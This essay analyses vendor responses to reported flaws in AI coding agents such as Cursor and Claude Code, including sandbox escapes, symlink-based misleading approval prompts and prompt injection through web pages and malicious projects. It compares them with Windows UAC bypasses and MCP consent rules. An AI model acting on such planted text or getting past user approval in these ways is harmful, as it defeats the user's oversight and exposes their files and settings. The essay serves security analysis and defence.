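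On 19 February 2026, Cato AI Labs reported two flaws to Cursor. Ravia (2026) explains in *DuneSlide* that text from an outside source, such as a web page, could lead Cursor to write outside the project and then escape its sandbox. Cursor rejected both reports four days later, saying its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers. Ravia objected that even an ordinary, well-known server could pass on an attacker's text. On 26 February, Cato took the reports directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened them. Version 3.0 fixed both flaws, and they received the identifiers CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549.

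This reversal had nothing to do with approval. The Hacker News noted that there was "no approval box to ignore", and Cursor's original objection was about where the malicious text came from. But DuneSlide does show that a first rejection may reveal little about a vendor's considered view. The same evidence was first judged outside the threat model, then rated critical after another team looked at it. That is a reason for some caution in treating Anthropic's one-day rejection of Wiz's report as its considered view, although Anthropic has since defended its reasoning in other cases.

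Wiz lists CVE-2026-50549 as the identifier for Cursor's part in GhostApproval, but Ravia lists it for the second DuneSlide flaw. The official record, MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), matches Ravia's account almost exactly. According to the record, Cursor normally checked where a link led before writing. When the check failed, Cursor used the link's own location inside the project instead and wrote "without approval". The severity score is for an attack that needs no user interaction, and the flaw is classified under mishandled links, not under CWE-451.

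In Wiz's account, by contrast, the user saw the proposed change and clicked Accept, and Cursor then wrote to the wrong place. The two findings most likely share an identifier because Cursor traced both to the same fault, in which the software could fail to track where a link led. One release fixed it. Cursor later told Adversa AI, similarly, that SymJack was a different way to exploit a link problem that someone else had already reported.

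Wiz and Ravia could both be right, then, but CVE-2026-50549 is poor evidence that Cursor regards a misleading prompt as a vulnerability, because the record describes the flaw as a write that nobody approved and doesn't mention what the user saw.

Wiz found that Antigravity's permission dialog showed the wrong path, and Google fixed the problem, though Wiz doesn't describe exactly what changed. But Google declined a very similar report, so the fix isn't a clear precedent.

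### SymJack and the approved command

Adversa AI published SymJack on 26 May 2026, a few weeks after TrustFall. It found that a malicious project could present what looked like routine file copying while the action really changed the agent's own settings, so that the attacker's code ran after a restart. The technique worked on command-line agents from six companies, whose answers, as Adversa AI reports them, were these:

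| Vendor | Response to SymJack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Declined | The user attacks themselves, and explicit approval is intended behaviour |
| OpenAI | Closed as a false positive | Theoretical, and the user approves the command |
| Anthropic | Rejected as out of scope | The program excludes such links, and trusting a folder makes the user responsible for its contents |
| Cursor | Declined as a duplicate | Another researcher had reported the link problem |
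| xAI, GitHub | No response by publication | None |

Google and OpenAI took the user's click as evidence that the product had worked. Adversa AI argues that the product failed at that point, because the user approved a copy and got a change of settings. It is less critical of Anthropic's answer, conceding that both sides can defend their reading of the program's rules. It reads the exclusion as meant for shortcuts that developers set up for themselves, not for links that an attacker plants in a project.

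Cursor's answer was different. It closed the report as a duplicate, which doesn't deny that the problem exists, because a duplicate describes something the vendor already knows about. But Cursor's fix for the link flaw in version 3.0 of its desktop editor didn't stop Adversa AI's test, which succeeded on a version of the command-line agent dated 20 May, seven weeks after that fix.

GitHub's Copilot CLI warned users when a link led outside the project, but the warning didn't help because it showed the link's own name or location instead of its destination.

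### Why Google fixed one report and declined the other

According to Adversa AI, Google declined SymJack because the victim has to copy a malicious project and then approve a command. GhostApproval in Antigravity also required the victim to copy a malicious project and approve a change, but Google didn't decline Wiz's report of it. If those steps make the user their own attacker, Google should have declined both. Anthropic also didn't dismiss a flaw just because it required a malicious project. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) records a sandbox flaw in Claude Code that required the user to copy such a project and run the agent in it, and Anthropic fixed it.

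So something else must explain the difference, and Google hasn't told either research team what it is, as far as their accounts show. Part of the reason may be that different people judged the reports, since Wiz's was about the Antigravity editor and Adversa AI's was about Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI. Wiz's attack also reached files elsewhere on the computer, while Adversa AI's attack on Google's tool changed settings inside a project the user had already trusted. Someone who thinks folder trust covers everything in the folder could say that Adversa AI's attack crossed no boundary.

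In GhostApproval, the agent's own editing tool wrote the file, and the product composed a prompt that named the wrong target. In SymJack, the agent instead proposed a command, and the prompt showed it word for word. A triager at Google could have correctly said that the SymJack prompt contained no false statement.

One difficulty for the accuracy argument is that a prompt can quote a command exactly and still mislead the user about its effect. Vendors can't promise to describe every effect, because a command can start a program that does almost anything, and nobody can reliably predict what it will do. If accuracy required describing every consequence, no prompt for a command would be accurate.

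A less strict standard would still cover SymJack, though. The command was a simple copy, and its destination was one of the few things the user had to judge. The link was already in place when the prompt appeared, so the product could have checked where the copy would land. A reasonable version of the accuracy argument would hold a vendor responsible for facts like that, which bear directly on the user's decision and which the product can easily check before showing the prompt. Google's two decisions conflict under that version. They are consistent only if showing the exact text of a command is always enough.

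Adversa AI compares Google's answer to the security industry's early dismissal of ClickFix, a type of attack that tricks people into running harmful commands themselves. The comparison supports the point that such attacks become common. But a ClickFix attacker deceives the victim, usually through a fake web page, and the computer itself supplies no false information. SymJack is the stronger case for calling the product defective, because the user relied on a screen that the vendor had designed for deciding whether to approve an action.

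### When the details are not part of the control

A dispute from November 2026 bears directly on this argument. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), citing coverage in two security outlets, reports that a researcher found the approval prompt in Claude Code's Visual Studio Code extension still showed only a symbolic link's location inside the project, even when the link pointed to a file elsewhere. The command-line version by then showed the real destination. The extension has more than 30 million installations, and the researcher says version 2.1.322 still had the problem.

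Anthropic closed the report as informative. According to the researcher, Anthropic said that the approval prompt was a sufficient safeguard, that the details displayed in it were not part of the security control, and that symbolic links fell outside the threat model for permissions. This is the researcher's account as reported in the press, so Anthropic's exact wording may have been more careful.

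The answer, as reported, is very hard to defend. If the details don't matter, a prompt that said only "Allow this?" would protect the user just as well. A click can limit the agent only if it permits some actions and not others, and the details distinguish them. Anthropic's own design choices also conflict with the answer, since Claude Code withholds some approvals when the user can't see everything they would cover.

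One of the researcher's two replies was that the public text of Anthropic's program on HackerOne contained no visible exclusion for such links. That conflicts with Adversa AI's account, in which HackerOne's staff cited such an exclusion in the spring. The text may have changed, or the staff may have relied on guidance that the public page doesn't show.

The researcher's better reply is that if trusting a folder meant trusting every link in it, the product would have no need to ask when a link leads outside the folder. Anthropic could answer that the prompt is an extra precaution that it doesn't promise will work. That answer is consistent, but Anthropic would then have to give up its claim that approving the prompt makes the user responsible, because it can't treat the prompt as optional when it fails and still rely on the user's approval of it.

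The researcher also gave examples in which trusting the folder was sensible. An attacker who takes over one engineer's account can add a link to a shared project, and colleagues receive it with their next update. In some permission modes, the extension can rename project files without asking, so a link the user had learned to recognise could reappear under a name that looks safe.

### What a later fix proves

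Researchers often cite a later product change as proof that a rejected report was right. Adversa AI says SymJack was "rejected on paper, and fixed in practice" by Anthropic. A fix after a rejection may be a silent admission, but it may also be routine hardening or unrelated to the report.

In the GhostApproval case, if Anthropic shipped its first warning on 5 February, as it says, Wiz's report of 14 February can't have caused it. That date is plausible, because GitLab dates its advisory on deny rules and links to 6 February, so Anthropic was evidently working on links that week. The report could have contributed to the later warnings Wiz saw in version 2.1.173, but continuing work on the same problem would explain them equally well.

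SymJack is somewhat better evidence of influence. Adversa AI compared two consecutive versions of Claude Code, 2.1.128 and 2.1.129, and found that the later one had new warnings for several of the files its attack could reach. The change came a few weeks after the rejection, which suggests a connection. But Anthropic had by then fixed several link flaws that other people had found, and more changes of this sort were likely anyway.

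The fix was also less complete than Adversa AI's summary implies. Adversa AI credits Claude Code with showing the real destination, but its own comparison shows that in version 2.1.129, the warning for one important settings file still gave the link's path. For a sensitive file outside the project, the only hint was in the wording of a secondary option, which users who chose the default probably wouldn't read.

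Anthropic's handling of its Visual Studio Code extension is evidence against the idea that it silently admitted a vulnerability when it improved the command-line version in the spring. A company that privately accepted that it had a vulnerability would presumably look for the same fault in its other products, but Anthropic reportedly still declined to treat the extension's prompt as a flaw in November. This fits a company that regards accurate destinations in prompts as a useful improvement that each product team can make on its own schedule, which is how Microsoft would handle a defense-in-depth feature.

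A later fix does at least show that the vendor could have given the user the missing information without making the product unusable. Before the spring of 2026, Anthropic might have argued that resolving links in every prompt was impractical or would confuse people. Its command-line tool now does this, so Anthropic can no longer make that argument for its extension, and Google and OpenAI would have trouble making it for theirs.

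## The case that a prompt is never a security boundary

Some people think vendors should treat every approval prompt as a defense-in-depth feature, because a security boundary has to hold whatever the user clicks. People approve things out of habit, in a hurry, or because somebody has fooled them, so a protection that their approval can remove depends on their attention.

A security boundary is instead a limit that software enforces without asking anyone. For example, a sandbox can confine an agent's commands to the project folder, and a network rule can keep the agent from sending data to any address outside a short list. A narrow credential also qualifies. If the cookbook's agent logs in with an account that can edit drafts but can't publish them, the forty wrong titles stay in the drafts, whatever the owner approves.

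On this view, vendors don't have to defend their prompts, and GhostApproval is a vulnerability only if the vendor had undertaken to keep the agent inside the project folder. If it had, the write to a file elsewhere is a vulnerability even though the user approved it, just as DuneSlide was a vulnerability in Cursor's sandbox although no prompt appeared. If it had not, no boundary failed, but the vendor has to admit that only the user's attention protected the rest of the computer from a stranger's project.

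Requiring a boundary to hold "whatever the user clicks" is a little too strict, because many enforced limits can be lifted with permission. In Codex, for example, approval allows an exception to the sandbox. Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*, written in 2007 by Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich, defines a boundary more carefully, as a wall that code and data can't pass unless a security policy authorizes it. For instance, one user can't read another's files without that user's permission, and any way around that requirement is a security bug. Russinovich was explaining why a well-known Windows prompt did not meet this definition.

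### Why Microsoft wouldn't defend its own prompt

The prompt belongs to User Account Control, or UAC, which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista. Before then, most people used Windows with full administrator rights, and programmers relied on that. Windows XP required administrator rights even to look at the time zone in its clock settings. With UAC, an administrator's programs start with ordinary rights. When a program needs more, the desktop dims and the user can allow or cancel the request in a dialog. Granting the extra rights is called elevation.

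The User Account Control dialog looks like a security control. Russinovich writes in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that a boundary between ordinary and elevated programs was an early design goal for Vista, but that Microsoft dropped it for the sake of usability and compatibility with existing software. The dialog that remained was mainly a convenience that saved people from switching accounts for every administrative task. If they had to switch, most would do it once and never switch back, and programmers would go on assuming that everyone was an administrator.

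Two weaknesses kept the prompt from being a security boundary. First, the dialog named the program that would receive administrator rights but not the other code that program would load, so malware already on the computer could change what the user was approving. Second, elevated programs ran in the same account as ordinary ones and shared many of their settings, which gave malware a way to influence them. Better wording could have reduced the first weakness but not the second.

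Russinovich understood why people expected more of the dialog, which implied that it was "a gateway to administrative rights for just the operation it describes". Researchers now expect almost exactly the same of an agent's approval prompt. Microsoft answered that it had never promised the dialog would work this way, and that ways around elevation, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs". In Softpedia's *Microsoft Top Vista Mitigations Are Not Security Features*, Russinovich recounted that even some of Microsoft's own security staff were disturbed to learn that it made no guarantees.

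### Nearly twenty years of bypasses

Windows 7 weakened the prompt further. Users had complained that Vista asked too often, and Russinovich thought that the vast majority didn't read the dialog. Microsoft therefore let many of Windows' own programs elevate without asking, and attackers could misuse some of them to get administrator rights without a prompt. Users could set Windows to always ask, as it had before, but few people change the default.

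Outsiders had trouble following the reasoning. istartedsomething's *UAC in Windows 7 still broken, Microsoft won't fix code injection vulnerability* (2009) was written by an enthusiast who no longer thought they understood what UAC was for.

Microsoft still holds the same position. Its servicing criteria list UAC's goal as preventing unwanted system-wide changes "without administrator consent", but Microsoft neither intends to service bypasses nor pays bounties for them.

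James Forshaw, a security researcher, has described the results, writing for Project Zero, Google's team that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. A public collection of UAC bypasses lists 81 techniques. Microsoft has closed some in major Windows updates without officially acknowledging it, but others still work silently on the latest version of Windows 11. Malware regularly uses known bypasses.

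The policy also affected what researchers told Microsoft. Many years ago, Forshaw noticed a possible UAC bypass but could not find a practical way to use it, and he decided "there was no point reporting it" because UAC was not a boundary. Microsoft therefore did not hear about the weakness, which later became exploitable in the feature it built to replace UAC's prompt.

### A prompt built to be defended

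That feature, Administrator Protection, still asks the user before giving a program administrator rights, but the approved program now runs in a hidden account that Windows manages, with files and settings separate from the user's own. Windows creates the administrator rights for that one program and destroys them when it ends. No program gets these rights without asking, and users can confirm with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN.

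Microsoft said it aimed to make the prompt defensible. In *Evolving the Windows User Model*, a post on a Microsoft blog, spoofy (2025) named a "strong security boundary" between elevated and ordinary programs as the main priority. Microsoft (2025) told programmers in *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* that the separate account would keep malware out of elevated programs, "thus making elevation a security boundary".

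Microsoft asked Forshaw to help find weaknesses before the release and promised to fix them. Forshaw found nine ways to get administrator rights silently. Some were old UAC bypasses with public test cases, and others were mistakes in the new feature. The one Forshaw considered most interesting grew out of the weakness left unreported years before. It depended on five separate Windows behaviours, and it was hard to say which of them was the bug.

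Five of the nine came from support for accessibility software. Screen readers and similar tools have to control the windows of elevated programs, so Windows gives them special powers without showing a prompt. A prompt isn't easy to add, because some users need the tool to click it. Under UAC, Microsoft had treated misuse of these powers as a low priority. Microsoft changed the design for Administrator Protection so that these tools run with a restricted version of the hidden account's rights and no longer share the user's settings, as Forshaw explained in a second article for Project Zero.

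Microsoft fixed all nine, some before the release and others through security bulletins. Forshaw credited the company with taking the boundary seriously, but wrote that more rigorous testing would have caught many of the older bypasses. Microsoft had built the new feature on UAC, so weaknesses it had been free to ignore for almost twenty years became vulnerabilities once it promised to defend the prompt. An agent vendor that doesn't fix misleading prompts today could face a similar backlog if it later promises to defend its prompts.

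### The promise Microsoft took back

Administrator Protection first shipped in an optional update in October 2025. By 1 December, Microsoft had disabled it because of what Forshaw called an application compatibility problem and Microsoft called a reliability problem. Microsoft turned it back on for testers in March 2026, according to *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026), and began a gradual release to other users on 27 August.

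The August release notes, Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), describe the feature as "not classified as a formal security boundary" and say it "hardens" Windows against attempts to gain higher privileges. They give no reason for the change from 2025. The feature was still off by default in late September, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026), although Microsoft said in May 2025 that it hoped to turn it on for everyone "very soon".

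This leaves the feature's status unclear. Microsoft's current documentation, *Administrator protection* (2026), still says the design ensures that nobody can tamper with elevated sessions "without proper authorization", which sounds very much like a security boundary. But Microsoft's servicing criteria, last revised in May 2026, don't list the feature as a boundary, so by default it isn't one.

A researcher who found a tenth bypass might argue that it breaks the boundary between users, which Microsoft does name, because elevated programs now run in a different account. Microsoft could answer that the hidden account belongs to the same person. Microsoft fixed the nine earlier bypasses, so it would probably fix this one in either case, but it no longer clearly says that it must.

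Microsoft also hasn't abandoned UAC, even though it doesn't promise to fix bypasses. It says recent updates have made it harder for programs to elevate without explicit consent, whether or not Administrator Protection is on. A vendor can therefore keep improving a prompt that it refuses to call a security boundary, but researchers and users have no basis for expecting it to fix a particular bypass.

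### What the precedent means for agents

The Windows history doesn't support the claim that a prompt can never be a security boundary. UAC and Administrator Protection ask the user nearly the same question, but they differ in how they elevate privileges after approval and in what Microsoft has said it will defend. When Microsoft intended elevation under Administrator Protection to be a boundary, it fixed silent bypasses of the prompt that it could have left unfixed in UAC. Whether a prompt is a boundary depends on how it is designed and on what the vendor promises to defend.

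A defender of the stricter view could answer that the separate account was the boundary and the prompt was only a way through it. This is partly right, because a prompt with no enforced separation behind it is easy to bypass. But Forshaw also counted gaining administrator rights without showing a prompt as a bypass, even if the program didn't tamper with anything in the hidden account. Forshaw therefore expected Microsoft to defend the need for consent as well.

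However, the expectation didn't extend to the prompt's accuracy. Forshaw assumed that a technique that showed a prompt was not a bypass, while noting for Project Zero that the text shown "doesn't necessarily correlate with the operation that is about to be performed". Forshaw also expected malware to keep getting administrator rights by pressing users to accept the prompt. This position is close to Anthropic's before-or-after rule, and researchers who want vendors to treat misleading prompts as vulnerabilities can't cite Administrator Protection as a precedent.

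Some agent prompts differ from the Windows prompt for administrator rights, though. A program with those rights can do almost anything, so no dialog could list the consequences of granting them. An agent's prompt to run an arbitrary command has the same problem, but its prompt to edit one file does not.

An agent vendor could also borrow the design. Approving an edit could unlock write access to one file, identified by its real location, for that edit only. If a malicious link led somewhere else, the operating system would refuse the write, even if the prompt had shown the wrong name. Vista also protected the dialog itself, displaying it on a separate desktop so that ordinary programs couldn't draw over the publisher's name. The facts in an agent's prompt likewise need to come from a part of the product that neither the model nor the project can alter.

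### What agent vendors treat as the boundary

In their documentation, agent vendors generally describe the sandbox as enforcing limits and the prompt as a way for the user to make decisions, as OpenAI does for Codex. This doesn't mean that approval has no security value, and OpenAI relied on approval when it closed the SymJack report.

Microsoft comes closest to the view that only enforced limits count. It disclaims automatic approval in Visual Studio Code. The Windows release notes that avoid calling Administrator Protection a "boundary" also introduce isolation for Microsoft Execution Containers, which Microsoft calls a "fast, lightweight boundary" for work such as coding agents and model-written code. The containers restrict access to files, the network and other parts of Windows according to a policy. Microsoft may still be committing to less than the word "boundary" suggests, because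 its servicing criteria don't name these containers either.

Cursor warns users in its documentation about skipping the prompt, while in its CVE for DuneSlide it treats the sandbox as something it has to repair. Neither document covers what Cursor owes someone misled by a prompt.

Anthropic's position is more mixed. It has issued CVEs for escapes from Claude Code's sandbox, as a vendor would for a security boundary, and according to Utevsky it also calls the folder trust dialog a boundary. But in November it reportedly excluded the details in an approval prompt from what it considers the security control.

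Google's conflicting decisions on SymJack and Antigravity don't settle the matter. Snowflake takes the strongest opposing position, counting approval flows among the trust boundaries its desktop agent enforces. Customers can hold Snowflake to that commitment, which Microsoft doesn't make for UAC.

### Can a click excuse what the prompt didn't guarantee?

If a vendor considers a prompt only a precaution that may fail, and not a security boundary, the user's click on it is an odd reason to close a report like GhostApproval. The vendor could treat the prompt as a boundary instead, but then showing the wrong file in it would be a vulnerability.

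Microsoft's UAC policy doesn't justify closing reports on the grounds that the user approved the action. Microsoft declines to service UAC bypasses because it never promised to prevent them, and it has said so publicly. It doesn't argue that the user consented, and in a silent bypass the user hasn't clicked anything. An agent vendor can copy this policy, but it would then have to close reports with "we don't promise that this prompt is accurate" instead of "the user approved the action". Vendors may prefer their current answer because customers learn much less from it.

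The best reply is that responsibility is separate from enforcement. A bank might ask a customer to confirm the payee and amount before it sends a transfer. The bank knows this won't stop every fraud, because some customers will confirm a payment to a swindler, but it can still say that a customer who confirmed the correct details made the decision. An agent vendor can likewise deny that its prompt is a security boundary and still hold users responsible for what they approve.

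This reply works well for informed approvals, but it doesn't help a vendor whose prompt was wrong, because a person's responsibility for a decision depends on what they were deciding about. If the bank's screen shows one payee and the bank pays another, the customer's confirmation is no defense, whatever the bank has said about the screen's value as a security control.

A vendor can therefore escape the dilemma by saying that a misleading prompt broke no boundary and so isn't a vulnerability under its policy. But it must then give up the claim that the user is responsible for an action the prompt misdescribed. The reported flaw would still be a product defect, and the remaining dispute would be whether it deserves a security fix.

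### Payments and emails

The view that only enforced limits count is harder to defend when an action is harmful only because the user didn't want it. Suppose an agent may send email for its user. A sandbox can restrict the agent to one mail server, and a credential can restrict it to one account. But neither can block a message triggered by an attacker's text while allowing one the user wanted, because both messages use the same server and account. The difference is what the user intended, so the software has to ask the user.

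A vendor can tighten the limits by restricting payments to known recipients, capping the amount, or holding each payment for an hour so that the user can cancel it. These measures reduce the possible loss, but a small unwanted payment to a known supplier still passes every check. Limits strict enough to block every unwanted payment would also block the payments the user wanted an agent to make.

Someone who insists on enforced limits can accept all this and conclude that a person, not the agent, should carry out payments. That is consistent, and for large sums it may be wise. The problem arises when a vendor lets the agent pay anyway and calls the approval prompt defense in depth. Microsoft leaves bypasses of defense-in-depth features unfixed because an attacker still needs something more. But when an agent can send money, the prompt may be the only remaining obstacle, and an attacker could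 get past it by making it show the wrong payee.

UAC is a poor guide to agent approval prompts because malware is already running on the computer by the time it tries to get past UAC. Russinovich pointed out that such malware can steal or delete all of the user's data without administrator rights, so the UAC prompt protects only what the malware can't already reach. An attacker's text in a web page can't do any of this until an agent acts on it, so an agent's approval prompt often comes before any harm.

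For payments, it may be better for the bank to ask the user for approval. If the bank's own app shows the payee and the amount, and the bank pays exactly what the app showed, a deceived agent can propose a bad payment but can't misdescribe it. The user could still approve it by mistake, but the consent screen would be part of an enforced limit because the bank would refuse any payment the user hadn't confirmed there.

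## What the Model Context Protocol requires about consent

Whether an approval prompt is a security boundary depends partly on what the vendor has promised, and most agent vendors have promised little about theirs. But most major coding agents connect to tool servers through MCP, so if MCP required a user's informed approval before every tool call, a researcher could hold all of those agents' vendors to the same rule.

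On a first reading, the Model Context Protocol requires user consent for tool use. According to the overview page of its *Specification* (2025-11-25 edition), "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code or Cursor. Inside it, a separate component called a client connects to each server, although people often call the whole application a client too.

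The word "must" is in lower case in this sentence, but the same page gives it a binding technical meaning only when it is in capitals.

### What the capitals mean

The convention comes from two documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Scott Bradner's RFC 2119 (1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement and SHOULD as a recommendation that an implementer may ignore for a valid reason in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the consequences. It didn't make clear whether the words also had these meanings in lower case. Barry Leiba's RFC 8174 (2017) specifies that they have them only when capitalized.

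The lower-case sentence can still be a requirement. Under Leiba's rule, lower-case words keep their ordinary English meaning, and "must" ordinarily expresses an obligation. Leiba also pointed out that a standard can impose requirements without using the special words at all. But because the word is in lower case, a researcher can't rely on Bradner's definition and has to work out from the rest of the specification how strictly its authors meant the sentence.

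The rest of the specification suggests that the sentence is a recommendation. It appears in a list of "key principles", and right after the list the specification acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It uses a capitalized keyword about consent only after that, when it says implementors SHOULD build "robust consent and authorization flows" into their applications. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* similarly says that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can refuse tool calls, but that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

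The wording on annotations, the labels a server attaches to its tools to describe how they behave, suggests that the authors chose SHOULD deliberately for consent. The overview uses a lower-case "should" for treating these labels as untrusted, and the tools page changes it to a capitalized MUST, with an exception for trusted servers. The wording on consent changed in the opposite direction, from a lower-case "must" on the overview to a capitalized SHOULD on the tools page. If the authors had wanted an absolute requirement to ask the user, they could have written MUST there too.

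The tools page also ends with a list of security duties. Servers MUST validate their inputs, control access, limit how often a tool runs and sanitize its output. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. agent-sh's *MCP-005*, a rule in a third-party checking tool, likewise records the consent requirement as a SHOULD, though it rates a missing consent step as high severity.

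MCP strongly recommends human approval but doesn't require it. A vendor that doesn't follow the recommendation ought to be able to explain why.

### What has changed between editions

The wording on consent has changed little between editions. The edition of 28 July 2026 is the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and it rebuilt much of the protocol's technical core. But the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of differences from the previous edition, lists no change to the rules on tool consent. The table compares the clauses, using the Model Context Protocol's tools page from 2024 and, for the newest overview, a draft from two weeks before the release.

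| Clause | Earlier edition | 2026-07-28 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Overview: hosts obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool | must (2025-11-25) | must (July draft) |
| Overview: users consent to and understand all data access and operations | must (2025-11-25) | must (July draft) |
| Overview: users understand each tool before authorizing it | should (2025-11-25) | should (July draft) |
| Overview: users approve any sampling request | must (2025-11-25) | Removed (July draft) |
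| Tools page: a human can refuse tool calls | SHOULD (2024) | SHOULD |
| Tools page: users confirm sensitive operations | SHOULD (2024) | SHOULD |
| Tools page: users see a tool's inputs before the call | SHOULD (2024) | SHOULD |

The deleted clause covers sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. The draft overview probably dropped the clause because the new edition deprecates sampling. But sampling still works during a wind-down of at least twelve months, so the draft removed a consent principle for a feature that products could still use.

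The edition also introduced interactive pages, with buttons and forms, that a server can supply for the host to display under an official extension. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, any action started from such a page takes "the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call". This rule is sensible because, if a button on the server's own page counted as approval, a malicious server could write both the request and the consent prompt. However, the rule adds nothing in a host that doesn't ask for consent.

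In early December 2026, the working draft of the Model Context Protocol's tools page still had the same consent clauses.

### What would satisfy the recommendation

Even a vendor that wants to follow the specification closely could read "explicit user consent before invoking any tool" as consent to each call or as consent to each tool before its first use. The neighbouring clause, that users should understand what a tool does "before authorizing its use", fits the second reading better, since people authorize the use of a tool once rather than for each call. On that reading, a user who chooses "always allow" for a tool has given the consent the overview requires.

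A folder trust dialog is harder to fit into the clause. A user who accepts a dialog that lists a project's tool servers has arguably consented to something about tools, but one who answers only whether they trust the folder has not explicitly consented to any tool and can't have understood what each one does. Utevsky compared dialogs of both kinds in the TrustFall report.

The tools page is loose about when a product should ask the user for approval. A stop button that the user can press while the agent works might be enough to provide "the ability to deny tool invocations". The next sentences recommend confirmation prompts "for operations", apparently all of them, but the security list at the end narrows this to sensitive operations and doesn't define "sensitive". A product that supports the Model Context Protocol can therefore offer settings that approve many actions automatically and still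 claim to follow the page.

Bradner's test for setting aside a SHOULD limits this freedom somewhat. Suppose the cookbook's owner has an agent count the recipes every night, using a read-only tool. The vendor has a good reason not to ask for approval, because the owner is asleep and the tool can't change or send anything. If the tool could email every subscriber, users' dislike of prompts would be a much weaker reason not to ask, because the consequences would be worse and the owner couldn't undo them.

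A misleading approval prompt is much harder to justify under the same test. A vendor may have good reasons not to interrupt the user, but it is hard to think of a reason to interrupt the user and then show the wrong inputs.

### Why the protocol leaves consent to the host

MCP can't enforce consent, as its specification acknowledges, because of how tool calls work. When an agent uses a tool, the client sends the server a message with the tool's name, the inputs, and some details about the software and protocol version. The message doesn't record whether a person approved the call, so the server can't tell whether the user studied it carefully or never saw it. Adding a field for approval wouldn't help much, since a careless or dishonest application could fill it in falsely.

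This doesn't fully explain the choice of SHOULD. A client can't verify that a server cleans up its output either, yet the specification makes that a MUST. Practical concerns probably also mattered, because a MUST would have put every unattended agent in breach of the standard.

The specification makes the host responsible for asking the user for consent. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host "enforces security policies and consent requirements" and handles the user's authorization decisions. Servers are meant to be easy to build, and they see only the parts of the conversation they need, so they couldn't judge what the user wanted. The host has the whole conversation and controls the user interface.

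According to the specification's overview, the application is supposed to make it possible for users to consent, understand and keep control. The specification doesn't make users responsible for what happens after they consent. Anthropic's position that users are responsible for reviewing what they approve comes from its own product documentation. A vendor is free to adopt that policy, but it can't cite MCP as the reason.

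### Stricter rules for installing a server

MCP does use capitals for consent in one case, starting a server on the user's own computer. Some applications let people install a local server by clicking a link, which makes the application run a command that someone else wrote. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), also known as SEP-1024, proposed rules for this in July 2025. It is one of the numbered proposals through which the MCP project changes its standard, and its status is "Final".

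Under these rules, an application that supports one-click setup MUST show a consent dialog before it runs any command to install or configure a local server. The dialog has to show the exact command "without truncation", including all its arguments, and warn clearly that the operation may be dangerous. The user has to approve by a deliberate action, such as clicking a button, and must be able to cancel. Without approval, the application MUST NOT run the command. Delimarsky mentions Visual Studio Code and Cursor as products that already had such dialogs.

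The requirement to show the whole command supports the argument that approval counts only if the prompt was accurate. Delimarsky evidently didn't think a click alone was enough, since a dialog that truncated the command would break the rule even if the user approved it.

But the rule requires only the exact text, not an explanation of what it will do. The SymJack prompt would have met this standard, since it showed a copy command word for word while hiding where the file would be copied. Delimarsky lists that kind of problem among the remaining risks, along with the possibility that users "may approve malicious commands despite warnings". The proposed response is clear warnings plus further protection such as sandboxing. That is close to how Microsoft treats a defense-in-depth feature, except that here the application must have one.

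It is unclear whether SEP-1024 covers TrustFall, in which one keypress on Claude Code's folder trust dialog started tool servers that the dialog hadn't mentioned. A researcher could argue that this is the silent execution Delimarsky wanted to end, and that a single keypress is about as close to one-click setup as a command-line program can get. Anthropic could answer that the rules concern installation through a link, and that a project which already contains its configuration involves no installation. SEP-1024's stated purpose supports the researcher, but Delimarsky limits its scope to "new installation flows", which gives Anthropic a reasonable defense.

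### What the MCP project counts as a vulnerability

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* covers flaws in the MCP specification and in the official SDKs, the code libraries that developers use to add MCP support to their products. Authorization bypasses, sandbox escapes, leaked access tokens and injection bugs all qualify if they arise there. Most faulty prompts fall outside this scope because they belong to the product that displays them. Cursor, for example, is responsible for the prompts it designs. The project's security group accepts questions about where to send a report and forwards them to the responsible team.

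The policy also excludes a large class of reports involving servers that run on the user's own machine. The application starts such a server as an ordinary program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). The SDKs don't protect either side from the other. The policy's reasoning is that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Developers who want to confine a local server have to do it themselves, because the stdio channel "is not a sandbox".

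If running a bad server is enough for a full compromise, the only way to prevent the harm is to decide not to run it. The policy leaves the choice to the application and its user. In April 2026, the security company OX Security publicly argued that this was a mistake.

### The dispute over local servers

OX Security found that the official MCP SDKs start a local server by running whatever command the configuration contains, and that the command runs even if it doesn't start a working server. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a systemic vulnerability in MCP and describes more than 30 disclosures to affected projects, at least ten of which led to CVEs rated high or critical. OX asked Anthropic to fix the root cause, for example by adding a list of permitted commands to the SDKs. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected".

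Anthropic had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025 but still maintained the reference SDKs that OX wanted it to change, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

Anthropic has the better case on the protocol itself. The main objection to OX's overall claim is set out in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* (Hirschberg, 2026). Hirschberg, the technology chief of another security company, ARMO, accepted OX's research and the individual CVEs but not the overall claim. Programming tools, including Git, Docker and Jupyter notebooks, normally have configuration files with a field that becomes a command. Such a field becomes a flaw when untrusted input can reach it across a trust boundary. By that test, a public website that lets strangers fill in the field has a serious vulnerability,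 and OX found several, but the fault is in the website rather than the protocol.

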